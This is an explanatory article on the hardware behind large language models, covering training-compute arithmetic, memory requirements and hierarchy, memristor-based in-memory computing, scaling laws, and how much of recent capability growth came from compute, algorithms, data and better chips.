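# Memory-Centric Computing, Memristors and the Hardware for Larger AI Models

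## What do large models need from their hardware?

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding agents, is a large collection of numbers and a fixed procedure for multiplying them. Almost all computers that run such models keep the numbers in memory chips and multiply them in a processor, and moving data between the two takes time and energy. Memory-centric computing covers designs that reduce this movement. Some of these designs use memristors, devices that store a number as an electrical resistance. What such hardware could contribute to larger models depends on how much arithmetic the models need and how much data a machine must store and move to do it.

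### Weights, tokens and training compute

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Meta's tokenizer for its Llama 3 models averages 3.94 characters of English per token, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The numbers inside the model are its weights, or parameters. The computer multiplies a numerical version of each token by the weights, layer after layer, to produce a probability for each possible next token. During training, the computer compares these predictions with real text and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Inference is using the model after training, with the weights fixed.

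A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one addition or multiplication, and FLOP/s is the rate at which a chip performs them. Multiplying an input by a weight and adding the result to a running total takes two FLOP, so sending one token forward through the model costs about 2 FLOP per parameter. Training then adds a backward pass, which works out how a change in each weight would alter the error, and this takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) combined the two into a rule that the field still uses:

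training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

Apertus, an open model trained in Switzerland, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The developers' estimate in *Apertus* (2025) is 6.74 × 10²⁴, about 7% higher. Part of the gap probably comes from attention, the step that relates each token to the others in the text, because the rule leaves out the share of attention's computation that grows with text length. The main run took about 6 million GPU-hours (a GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the standard AI chip), or roughly 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per GPU. Chips in large training runs usually reach only 30–50% of their peak rate. *Estimation*, a methods page from the research group Epoch AI, attributes the shortfall to memory bottlenecks and network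 delays, among other things.

The rule in this form suits dense models, in which every token uses every parameter, as *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) notes when applying it. Many of the largest open models are now mixtures of experts, in which much of the network is divided into blocks called experts and each token passes through only a few of them. For these models, N counts only the active parameters, a convention that Epoch AI and *ÜberWeb* (2026) follow.

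Kimi K2, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 1.04 trillion parameters, but only 32 billion are active for any one token. With 15.5 trillion training tokens, the rule gives about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for training. That is less than half the arithmetic Apertus needed, but Kimi K2 has fifteen times as many weights, and the hardware must store all of them.

Developers accept this trade because it reduces the compute needed to reach a given prediction error. In small-scale experiments that Moonshot describes in *Kimi K2* (2025), models with 48 times as many experts as they used per token needed 1.69 times less compute than models with 8 times as many. Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*, the model card for the successor, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) described Kimi K3 in July 2026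 as the largest model whose weights anyone can download.

### What a machine must store

Training needs far more memory than the weights alone. For each weight, the machine also stores a gradient, computed in the backward pass, which indicates which way and how strongly to adjust the weight, and optimizer state, the values that the update procedure keeps between steps. Adam, a widely used optimizer, keeps two running averages per weight. *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on fitting large models into GPU memory, counts 2 bytes for a 16-bit weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise 32-bit copy of the weight, and 4 for each of the two averages. The total is 16 bytes per parameter, or 16,000 GB for a model with one trillion parameters. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses the same accounting.

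Moonshot departed from the usual setup when it trained Kimi K2, using an optimizer that keeps one running average instead of two and holding the gradients at 32 bits. The weights and gradients together took about 6 TB of memory, which the engineers spread over groups of 256 GPUs.

Training must also store activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass that the backward pass needs again. Their size depends on how much text the machine processes at once. *ZeRO* gives the example of a model with 1.5 billion parameters training on 32 passages of about a thousand tokens each. Its activations fill about 60 GB, compared with 24 GB for everything in the 16-byte count. Discarding most of the activations and recomputing them when needed cuts the 60 GB to about 8 GB but adds about a third more computation. Kimi K2's activations did not fit in the remaining GPU memory, so the team recomputed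 some, compressed others to 8 bits and moved the rest to the servers' CPU memory.

Inference doesn't need gradients or optimizer state, so the memory holds mainly the weights. Engineers can shrink these by quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits. The table below shows how much memory the weights of a one-trillion-parameter model take. The last column divides that amount by 288 GB, the memory of NVIDIA's Rubin GPU according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*.

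| What the memory holds | Bytes per parameter | Total for one trillion parameters | Rubin GPUs needed to hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training state with Adam, without activations | 16 | 16,000 GB | 56 |
| Weights at 16 bits | 2 | 2,000 GB | 7 |
| Weights at 8 bits | 1 | 1,000 GB | 4 |
| Weights at 4 bits | 0.5 | 500 GB | 2 |

Multiplying a model's parameter count by the bits per weight gives only a minimum for the memory its weights need, because low-precision formats also store scaling factors and engineers often leave sensitive parts of a model at higher precision. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) puts the minimum memory for serving the language model A.X K2 at 646 GB with 8-bit weights and 370 GB in a 4-bit version that compresses only the experts, a saving of 43% rather than the 50% that halving every weight would give. The 4-bit version kept 99.0% of the average score over eleven tests.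 Scores fell by about 2.5 points on two mathematics tests and hardly at all on several others.

Inference also needs memory for the KV cache. Attention relates each new token to all the earlier ones, so the machine stores intermediate results for every earlier token (its "keys" and "values") instead of recomputing them. The cache grows with the length of the text, and every conversation needs its own. Its size also depends heavily on the model's design. According to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), the cache for a million tokens takes 22.9 GiB (about 25 GB) in Kimi K3, around a thirteenth of what it takes in the dense Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion parameters. At that ratio, the Llama model would need over 300 GB for one million-token text, more than twice the size of its 16-bit weights.

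### The memory hierarchy

No single kind of memory is both fast and large, so computers combine several. SRAM sits on the processor chip and is very fast, but each bit takes up a lot of area. Ordinary DRAM sits on separate chips and packs bits much more densely. It stores them as small electric charges that leak away and need constant refreshing. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is stacked DRAM placed beside the AI chip in the same package and joined to it by thousands of short connections. Flash is denser and cheaper still, and it is the only one of the four that keeps its data without power.

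The table gives an example of each. The SRAM figures are those NVIDIA publishes for its Groq 3 inference chip, and the HBM figures are for the Rubin GPU. The other two rows are ballpark values from *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026), by Google engineers Ma and Patterson. Bandwidth is how many bytes per second a chip can read from the memory. Dividing capacity by bandwidth gives the time to read the whole memory once.

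| Memory | Example | Capacity | Bandwidth | Time to read it all | Keeps data without power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip SRAM | Groq 3 chip | 0.5 GB | 150,000 GB/s | 3 microseconds | No |
| HBM | Rubin GPU | 288 GB | 22,000 GB/s | 13 milliseconds | No |
| Ordinary DRAM | DDR5 module | 64 GB | 51 GB/s | 1.3 seconds | No |
| Flash | Flash card | 4,096 GB | 4 GB/s | 17 minutes | Yes |

The trillion-parameter model has 500 GB of weights at 4 bits. Storing them in SRAM would take 1,000 Groq chips, or about four of NVIDIA's 256-chip racks. Two Rubin GPUs can hold them in HBM and read them all in about 11 milliseconds. Eight DDR5 modules can also hold them, but reading them all takes over a second, even in parallel. One flash card could hold eight copies of the model but would take about two minutes to read one. Flash also wears out with repeated writing, which is a serious problem for a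 KV cache that changes with every token, but not for fixed weights.

Moving data farther takes more energy as well as more time. Fetching a byte from DRAM uses about 100 times as much energy as fetching it from on-chip SRAM, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026).

### Prefill, decode and batch size

Inference has two phases. In prefill, the machine processes all the tokens of the user's input in parallel, much as in training. In decode, it produces the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. A 1,000-token question with a 500-token answer therefore needs one large parallel pass, followed by about 500 small sequential steps. Ma and Patterson note that datacenter operators often run the two phases on different servers.

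Each decode step needs the weights, and reading terabytes of them to produce a single token would be wasteful. Operators therefore process requests from many users together. The batch size is the number of requests that share one reading of the weights. In a dense model, each request in the batch adds about 2 FLOP per parameter, while the time spent reading the weights stays the same (Erdil, 2025, *Inference Economics of Language Models*). Batching does not reduce reads of the KV caches, since each cache belongs to one request. Speed is limited by whichever takes longer, the arithmetic or the memory reads, and in decode it is usually the memory reads.

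Memory capacity alone is a poor guide to how many chips a model needs. At 4 bits, the weights of Kimi K3 take up about 1,400 GB and would fit on five Rubin GPUs. But in its launch announcement, Kimi recommends 64 or more accelerators, because inference runs more efficiently across a large group of chips with fast links between them.

### Three meanings of "efficiency"

Claims about new hardware often come in orders of magnitude, each a factor of ten. By the 6 × N × D rule, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters took 5.4 × 10²² FLOP to train. Meta's compute budget for its 405-billion-parameter model was 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 700 times as much, or nearly three orders of magnitude. A claim of "ten times more efficient" is harder to interpret because people use "efficient" for at least three different ratios.

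Chip designers usually measure energy efficiency in TOPS/W, trillions of operations per second per watt, which equals trillions of operations per joule. The Apertus team estimated that its training run used 5 GWh, counting the processor modules but not cooling. Dividing the run's 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP by that energy gives about 0.37 trillion operations per joule. Such figures are comparable only at the same precision, because multiplying two 4-bit numbers takes much less circuitry and energy than multiplying two 16-bit numbers. Peak figures also apply only when data arrive on time.

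Buyers care about operations per dollar. A simple measure is price-performance, which is computing speed divided by the price of the chip. Ma and Patterson prefer to divide by the total cost of ownership, which includes electricity. A chip that halves the energy per operation but costs three times as much could easily be a worse purchase.

Capability per operation depends on the model and its training, so it can improve without any change in the chips. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, analysed more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a 90% confidence interval of about 2 to 22 months. At the central rate, the compute needed falls tenfold in a little over two years.

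News coverage easily confuses the efficiency of a model with the efficiency of its hardware. Moonshot says that Kimi K3 has about 2.5 times the "scaling efficiency" of Kimi K2, and credits changes in architecture, training and data. Xinhua reported this as a 250 percent increase in "computing efficiency" achieved "despite constrained hardware resources". A 250 percent increase would be a factor of 3.5, and the company's claim is about capability per operation, not how many operations a chip performs per joule or per dollar.

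### Memory-centric computing and memristors

Computers have kept memory separate from the processor since the early days of computing, and engineers call the resulting delay in moving data between them the von Neumann bottleneck. *Memory Is All You Need*, a survey by Wolters, Yang and colleagues (2024), cites studies in which even the most powerful processors sometimes spent 60% or more of their time waiting for data. Memory-centric designs try to reduce this delay by computing closer to the data. Near-memory computing puts digital logic on a separate die (a single piece of silicon) next to or under the memory. In-memory computing computes on the memory die, or inside the memory array itself. Ma and Patterson complain that recent papers blur this distinction, which matters because logic on its own die can use a manufacturing process made for logic, while logic on a DRAM die has to share the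 space and has a tight limit on power and heat.

A memristor is a device with two terminals whose electrical resistance can be set by a circuit and is retained without power. The term here includes resistive RAM and phase-change memory. Memristors can store a model's weights permanently, as flash does, but they can also compute with them, which flash normally does not. A grid of memristors, called a crossbar, can multiply a whole matrix of weights by a list of inputs in one step, without first moving the weights to a processor. Crossbars are of interest for language models because most of the models' work is matrix multiplication. However, the calculation is analog, so it represents numbers as physical currents instead of digital values. Wolters and colleagues warn that the analog values are difficult to set, that inaccuracies can develop over time, and that the model's nonlinear operations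 do not map easily onto a crossbar.

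## Have past gains in capability come from more compute?

Language models have improved greatly since 2020, and the compute used to train the leading ones has grown about ten-thousandfold. Controlled experiments show that more compute makes a model better at predicting text. It is harder to show that compute also produced the broader gains in ability, because the companies that bought the most chips also tended to have the best data, algorithms and engineers. The evidence indicates that compute produced most of the gains in the leading models up to early 2025, but its share since then is less certain.

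### The scaling laws

Researchers use a model's loss to measure how well it predicts text. At each position in a test text, they take the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is the average of these values over the whole text. It would be 0.69 if the model gave every correct token a probability of 50%, and 2.30 if it gave each one 10%.

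For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens to measure how the loss depends on scale. When they divided the compute well between model size and data, the loss followed a power law, proportional to C^−0.050, where C is the training compute. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplied the loss by 10^−0.050 ≈ 0.89, an 11% reduction. The shape of the network mattered far less, and varying the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss only slightly.

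Kaplan's team also concluded that most of any additional compute should go into a bigger model. With ten times the compute, the model should grow more than fivefold and the data less than twofold. Developers followed this advice. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and both trained on only 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and found that this balance was wrong. They concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in about equal proportion. They traced the disagreement partly to the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights and normally shrinks during a run. Kaplan's team used the same learning rate schedule for every run. When they measured a model that had seen little data, its learning rate had not yet come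 down, so the model looked worse than it would have if the run had been planned to stop at that point.

To test the new rule, DeepMind trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, over 7 points higher than Gopher.

Hoffmann's team summarised their runs in a formula that researchers still use:

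L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, and N and D mean the same as in the 6 × N × D rule. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can predict text with certainty. The second term is the extra loss from a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from limited data. These two terms add up to the reducible loss, the part that more compute can remove.

The constants in the original paper turned out to be wrong. They implied that the best model would use about 70 training tokens per parameter, whereas Chinchilla used 20 and the paper's two other methods also supported a figure near 20. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points by reading the colours of dots in one of the paper's charts, and fitted the formula again. They found two mistakes. The original team had rounded the constants too heavily,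 and their fitting program had stopped early because it averaged the errors instead of adding them up, as one of the lead authors later confirmed. The corrected formula is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

and it gives a best ratio of around 20 tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) altered the original analysis in several ways and confirmed its guidance on how to divide compute. The exact form of the equation is less secure. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different one, whose error on one large set of training runs was about a third of the Chinchilla formula's when predicting larger models. In the farthest extrapolation the two did about equally well.

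### What ten times more compute does to the loss

The formula can be combined with the rule C = 6ND to find the best use of any budget. Since D = C/(6N), a larger model leaves fewer tokens to train it on. The reducible loss is smallest where a small change in N no longer alters the sum of the two terms, which happens when

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The two terms therefore stay in a fixed proportion as the budget grows. For that to hold, N must grow as C^(β/(α+β)) and D as C^(α/(α+β)), and both terms shrink at the same rate:

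reducible loss ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

With the corrected constants, the exponent is 0.3478 × 0.3658 / 0.7136 = 0.178. Ten times as much compute therefore cuts the reducible loss by 34% (10^−0.178 = 0.66). This requires a model with 3.3 times as many parameters and 3.1 times as much data. The table applies the formula to larger runs and to Chinchilla, which had almost exactly the best balance of parameters and data for its compute budget.

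| Compute relative to Chinchilla | Parameters | Training tokens | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.157 | 1.974 |
| 10 | 228 billion | 4.3 trillion | 0.104 | 1.921 |
| 100 | 742 billion | 13 trillion | 0.069 | 1.886 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 trillion | 41 trillion | 0.046 | 1.863 |

The total loss falls by less than 3% in the first step and by smaller amounts after that. But small differences in loss can accompany large differences in ability. According to the same formula, Gopher's loss was about 2.00 and Chinchilla's 1.97, a difference of little more than 1%, yet Chinchilla scored over 7 points higher on MMLU.

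The lower rows are also less certain than the upper ones. The largest model in Hoffmann's experiments had about 16 billion parameters, so most of the table is extrapolation. The standard error on E is 0.03, which is not much smaller than the reducible loss in the last row. The constants apply only to one architecture and one collection of text, so a better architecture or cleaner data would change them.

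### How fast compute and capability have grown

Training compute for the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), or about 10,000-fold in total. Developers used more chips, bought better ones and trained for longer, and the cost of training rose about 3.5-fold a year. If they had kept to the Chinchilla recipe throughout, the formula implies that the reducible loss would have fallen by about four-fifths.

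Longer training runs will probably soon stop adding to the growth in compute. Epoch AI estimates that the length of leading training runs has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020. It puts the longest sensible run at about nine months, because a developer who starts later can use better hardware and algorithms. It expects leading runs to reach that limit around 2027.

Capability is harder to measure than compute, because models soon get nearly everything right on any given benchmark, or standard test. Epoch AI's answer is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which joins many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI fits the following formula to all the scores at once:

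expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, which describes how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Two models can be compared even if they took different tests, as long as other models link the tests. At launch the index used 1,123 results from 147 models on 39 benchmarks.

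The index's units are arbitrary: Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score. The points can be compared with the time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete about half the time. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon. Faults in the benchmarks also affect the index. Developers can tune their models to particular tests, and they report some of the scores themselves, though Epoch AI also runs its own tests to limit cherry-picking. Epoch AI switched the index to a Bayesian statistical model in November 2026, according to its *Our latest work*.

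The highest score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. These models are trained to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Models without this training have improved by 6 points a year. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score in September 2026, at 166, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

The fivefold annual growth in training compute cannot explain this acceleration, because that growth began years earlier. Compute may still have driven most of the gains before reasoning models, but the fact that compute and capability rose together is weak evidence for that, because over the same years developers also collected more and better data, improved their algorithms, and spent much more money to hire more researchers.

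### Separating compute from algorithms

Scaling-law experiments vary scale while holding the training recipe fixed, so they can show that compute causes the loss to fall. To find out what caused the differences among real models, researchers have to use statistics or repeat past developments at small scale.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, ran a regression on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to estimate the separate effects of training compute, release period and developer on performance. They measured performance as the log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), of each model's score p on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The release-period effect represents improvements shared across the field, and the developer effect represents a company's own know-how, the "secret sauce" of the title. Ten times more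 compute added 0.79 to the log-odds, which would raise a score of 50% to 69%.

The best model in the data from the first period, Llama 2 70B, scored 30%, and the best from the last, GPT-4.5, scored 85%, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds. In the regression, compute contributes +2.9 to that gain, shared progress +0.7 and the developer +0.3. The remaining −1.3 arises because GPT-4.5 scored lower than its compute, date and developer would predict. Compute accounted for 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's.

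Three things weaken this result. First, OpenAI never disclosed GPT-4.5's compute, so its place in the data depends on an outside estimate, although compute remained the main driver when Mertens and colleagues left such estimates out. Second, Llama 2 70B was a poor stand-in for the frontier of 2023. It used about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, whereas GPT-4, released four months earlier, used about 2 × 10²⁵, according to Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*. The data therefore show the best model's compute growing 5,000-fold in under two years, whereas the increase from GPT-4 would be about 200-fold. Third, compute had a smaller effect among large models. In the upper half of the major developers' models by compute, a tenfold increase in compute added only 0.47 to the log-odds. At that rate, the same 5,000-fold increase would still account for 1.7 of the 2.5, or about 70% of the gain.

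Compute explains much less of the variation in scores when smaller models are included, at 32% across all 809 models. One model could turn compute into performance more than 40 times as efficiently as another from the same company. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a low score of 15%, after correcting for guessing, fell 50-fold over the period. It fell nearly 8,000-fold when Mertens and colleagues included small developers. So algorithms and know-how did much to reduce the compute needed for existing abilities, while new levels of ability came mostly from larger training runs.

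Even this split may credit algorithms with gains that depended on compute. Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to reproduce that gain by experiment (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025). They trained small models with and without well-known improvements, and measured how much more compute the older version needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements cut the compute needed by less than half. Combined, they made the modern design 7.9 times as efficient as the oldest one, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate savings.

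The largest saving came from replacing LSTMs, which process text one token after another, with Transformers, the design behind today's language models. This saving grew with scale. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at an easy loss target and 29 times as efficient at a harder one. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, gives a factor of 352. The move from Kaplan's balance of parameters and data to Chinchilla's contributes a factor of 3.7, and the remaining improvements contribute 2.6. The product is about 3,360. The first two changes, which both depend on scale, account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

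If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a developer who had stayed at small scale would have gained little from ten years of better algorithms, and a slowdown in compute growth would slow algorithmic progress. However, the finding depends on a very long extrapolation. The Transformers in the scaling experiments had at most 29 million parameters and the LSTMs at most 20.5 million. Anson Ho, who led the earlier study, points out in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, about five orders of magnitude below the scale that the conclusion is about. He was discussing an earlier version of the paper, in which the total gain was over 20,000 at 10²³ FLOP. When extrapolating that far, small changes in the measured slopes greatly change the result. Ho and colleagues had looked for gains that grow with scale in their data on published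 models and judged the effect negligible.

The direction of cause is also uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past algorithms favoured large scale, but suggests that researchers may have developed them because compute was growing. If compute had been fixed, the same researchers might have looked for methods that work well on small machines, and found some. The experiments can't rule this out because they only tested methods that the field had adopted.

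Gundlach and colleagues also left out data, which may have mattered more than any of the changes they tested apart from the Transformer. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, chose one published training recipe and one public text dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of the two, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. For models trained with 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and six years of better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Changing both from their 2019 to their 2025 versions reduced it by a factor of about 15, or 1.57 per year.

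These runs were tiny, and Patel and Han expect careful filtering to matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text too. They also warn against undervaluing work on model design, much of which made larger runs possible by keeping training stable and fitting it into the available memory and bandwidth. A comparison at one small compute budget can't show that benefit.

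### The case against scaling

The computer scientist Sara Hooker is the best-known critic of the emphasis on compute. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) examined whether bigger is always better, after governments had begun to regulate models by their training compute. Her later essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, argues that the relationship between training compute and performance is highly uncertain and changing quickly. Her main evidence is that small models now routinely beat much larger predecessors. Llama 3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of the parameters. Submissions to a public leaderboard over two years show the same trend.

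Part of the explanation is that a small model can take a lot of compute to train. The Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but a company serving a model to millions of people also cares about the cost of running it. Developers therefore train small models on far more data than the rule recommends, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on up to 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter, and *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) reports that the model was still improving at that point. By the 6 × N × D rule, this took 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, more than twice the compute of GPT-3, which has over twenty times as many parameters.

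Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 8B were trained with almost the same amount of compute, about 8 × 10²³ FLOP. When Epoch AI launched its index, they scored nearly the same, 116.8 and 116.4. With similar compute, a ninefold difference in parameters made almost no difference to capability in this pair. The larger Falcon 180B scored 114.0.

But compute doesn't explain everything Hooker describes. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does much better on MMLU than GPT-3, though Ho notes that the two took the same amount of compute to train. His best guess is that the compute needed for a given capability now falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. At tenfold, better software would contribute more each year than the fivefold growth in training compute. Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and cites Parker Whitfill's argument that the growth rate in his 2024 study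 could be as much as nine times too high. Compute remains useful as software improves, because a developer can use a more efficient training method to build either a cheap small model or a more capable large one, and the leading companies do both.

Hooker also objects that scaling laws reliably predict only training loss, not what a model will be able to do. Dubach (2026), in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, presents this as one of Hooker's central points. The objection is fair, because the derivation above gives a loss, and nobody has a formula that turns a loss of 1.92 into a list of abilities. Average performance is more predictable than single skills, though. Mertens and colleagues found that log-odds on MMLU-Pro rise fairly steadily with the logarithm of compute, with a lot of scatter around the trend.

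In *The Scaling Paradox*, the philosopher Toby Ord accepts that scaling works but questions whether the returns are good. Each step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 to GPT-4 took about 70 times as much compute. Ord argues, in work published by Forethought, that needing so large an increase for one visible improvement would count as failure in any other field. The Chinchilla formula predicts similarly poor returns, with 70 times the compute cutting the reducible loss by a little over half. Whether the improvement is worth the money depends on how much it earns and how quickly compute gets cheaper.

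The gains from reasoning models are harder to attribute to compute. These models are trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and Arden Berg that the change from ordinary to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in training compute. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on reinforcement learning and other later stages of training with a smaller model. GPT-5 still scored higher on the index, with 150 to GPT-4.5's 136. In February 2026, Ho observed that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thought better data was the more likely explanation. Mertens and colleagues excluded reasoning models from their main analysis because they had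 no figures for the compute used while answering. When they added the ten reasoning models in their data, progress at the frontier depended less on scale, though scale was still the largest factor.

Some of the gain from reasoning comes from compute that training totals leave out. Epoch AI's published results show that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 36% of the problems in a mock version of a US mathematics competition when it answered directly, and 78% with a budget of 32,000 tokens for reasoning. Its overall score on Epoch AI's index rose from 138.1 to 142.5 with no change to its weights. Reinforcement learning uses compute in a similar way, since the model must generate many attempts to learn from. Epoch AI expected GPT-5's smaller training run to be an exception, and predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. Hardware will matter for these methods too,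 but the demands are different, because long reasoning consists mostly of decode steps and so depends heavily on memory bandwidth.

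## How much have better chips contributed?

Better chips account for roughly a quarter of the growth in training compute since 2020, or about a factor of ten. Bigger budgets account for most of the rest.

### Splitting the growth in compute

The compute in a training run is the money spent on it multiplied by the compute that each dollar buys. Alongside the 3.5-fold annual growth in training cost, Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. The product of the two is 5.2, close to the fivefold annual growth in compute. Because the two factors multiply, a fair comparison of their shares uses logarithms:

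better chips: ln 1.49 / ln 5 = 0.25

more spending: ln 3.5 / ln 5 = 0.78

The shares add up to slightly more than 1 because 5.2 is slightly more than 5. If chips' share was a quarter throughout the ten-thousandfold growth since 2020, better chips contributed a factor of about 10 and spending a factor of about 1,000.

These figures cover different periods, since the compute trend starts in 2020 and the price-performance trend in 2023. But price-performance improved at the same rate over a longer period. According to Epoch AI, NVIDIA's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, but has roughly 200 times the performance. Performance per dollar therefore rose about 37-fold, or 49% a year over nine years.

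Longer runs don't appear separately in this split, because using the same chips for twice as long costs about twice as much. Epoch AI has also divided the growth by its physical causes, using records of leading models since 2018. The shares below follow from its median estimates.

| Source of growth | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share on a log scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster chips | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48× | 27% |
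| More chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91× | 41% |
| Longer runs | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71× | 33% |

The three factors multiply to growth of 3.6-fold a year, while training compute grew 4.2-fold a year over the same period. The gap arises because many models' records lack one of the three figures. The estimated growth in chip speed also depends on the starting year, and is 1.6-fold a year with data from 2017 onwards.

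Both methods attribute about a quarter of the growth to better chips, but only price-performance takes the price of the chips into account. A chip that is twice as fast and twice as expensive counts as progress in the table but does not improve price-performance.

The cost figure is probably the weakest part of the first calculation. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that the hardware and energy cost of frontier training runs had grown only 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.0 to 3.1. Compute grew 4.2-fold a year, so better chips and better use of them would account for a factor of 1.7 a year, or 39% of the growth. Chips' share could be closer to two-fifths than a quarter. Epoch AI also estimates that GPUs make up only about half of the cost of training, and other hardware and energy the rest, so halving the price of GPUs alone would cut the total by about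 a quarter.

### Why price-performance moves in steps

Epoch AI measures price-performance by dividing the combined performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid for them, adjusted for inflation. It defines performance as peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. Doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long therefore doesn't raise a chip's measured performance.

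From early 2023 to mid-2024 the average rose by only 6% a year, as buyers kept getting nearly the same chip at nearly the same price. NVIDIA's H100 and the closely related H200 accounted for just over 70% of spending in each of the first three quarters of 2024, and the H100's price had fallen only from about $30,000 in 2023 to $28,000.

NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, changed this. Its GB200 had almost twice the H100's performance per dollar, and the later GB300 had about 2.3 times the H100's. Blackwell chips accounted for 20% of spending in the last quarter of 2024, 60% by the second quarter of 2025 and 79% by the end of that year. Over that period, average performance per dollar was roughly doubling each year.

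The average of 49% a year therefore depends heavily on the dates it covers. The series spans twelve quarters and includes only one large change of chip generation. If it had ended in mid-2024, it would have shown almost no progress.

Prices also depend on profit margins. The TPU v6e, a chip Google designed for its own AI work, has nearly six times the H100's performance per dollar in the same data. But Epoch AI uses the price that Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the H100's price includes NVIDIA's margin. Competition could improve price-performance a good deal with no change in the technology.

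Over a longer period the trend is slightly slower. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, collected data on 102 chips released between 2007 and 2025. Peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic rose by 62% a year, launch prices by 15% and speed per dollar by 41%, while memory bandwidth rose by only 23%. Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, estimated that 16-bit speed grew by 36% a year, not counting the additional gains from matrix units, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once.

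### What earlier changes of design delivered

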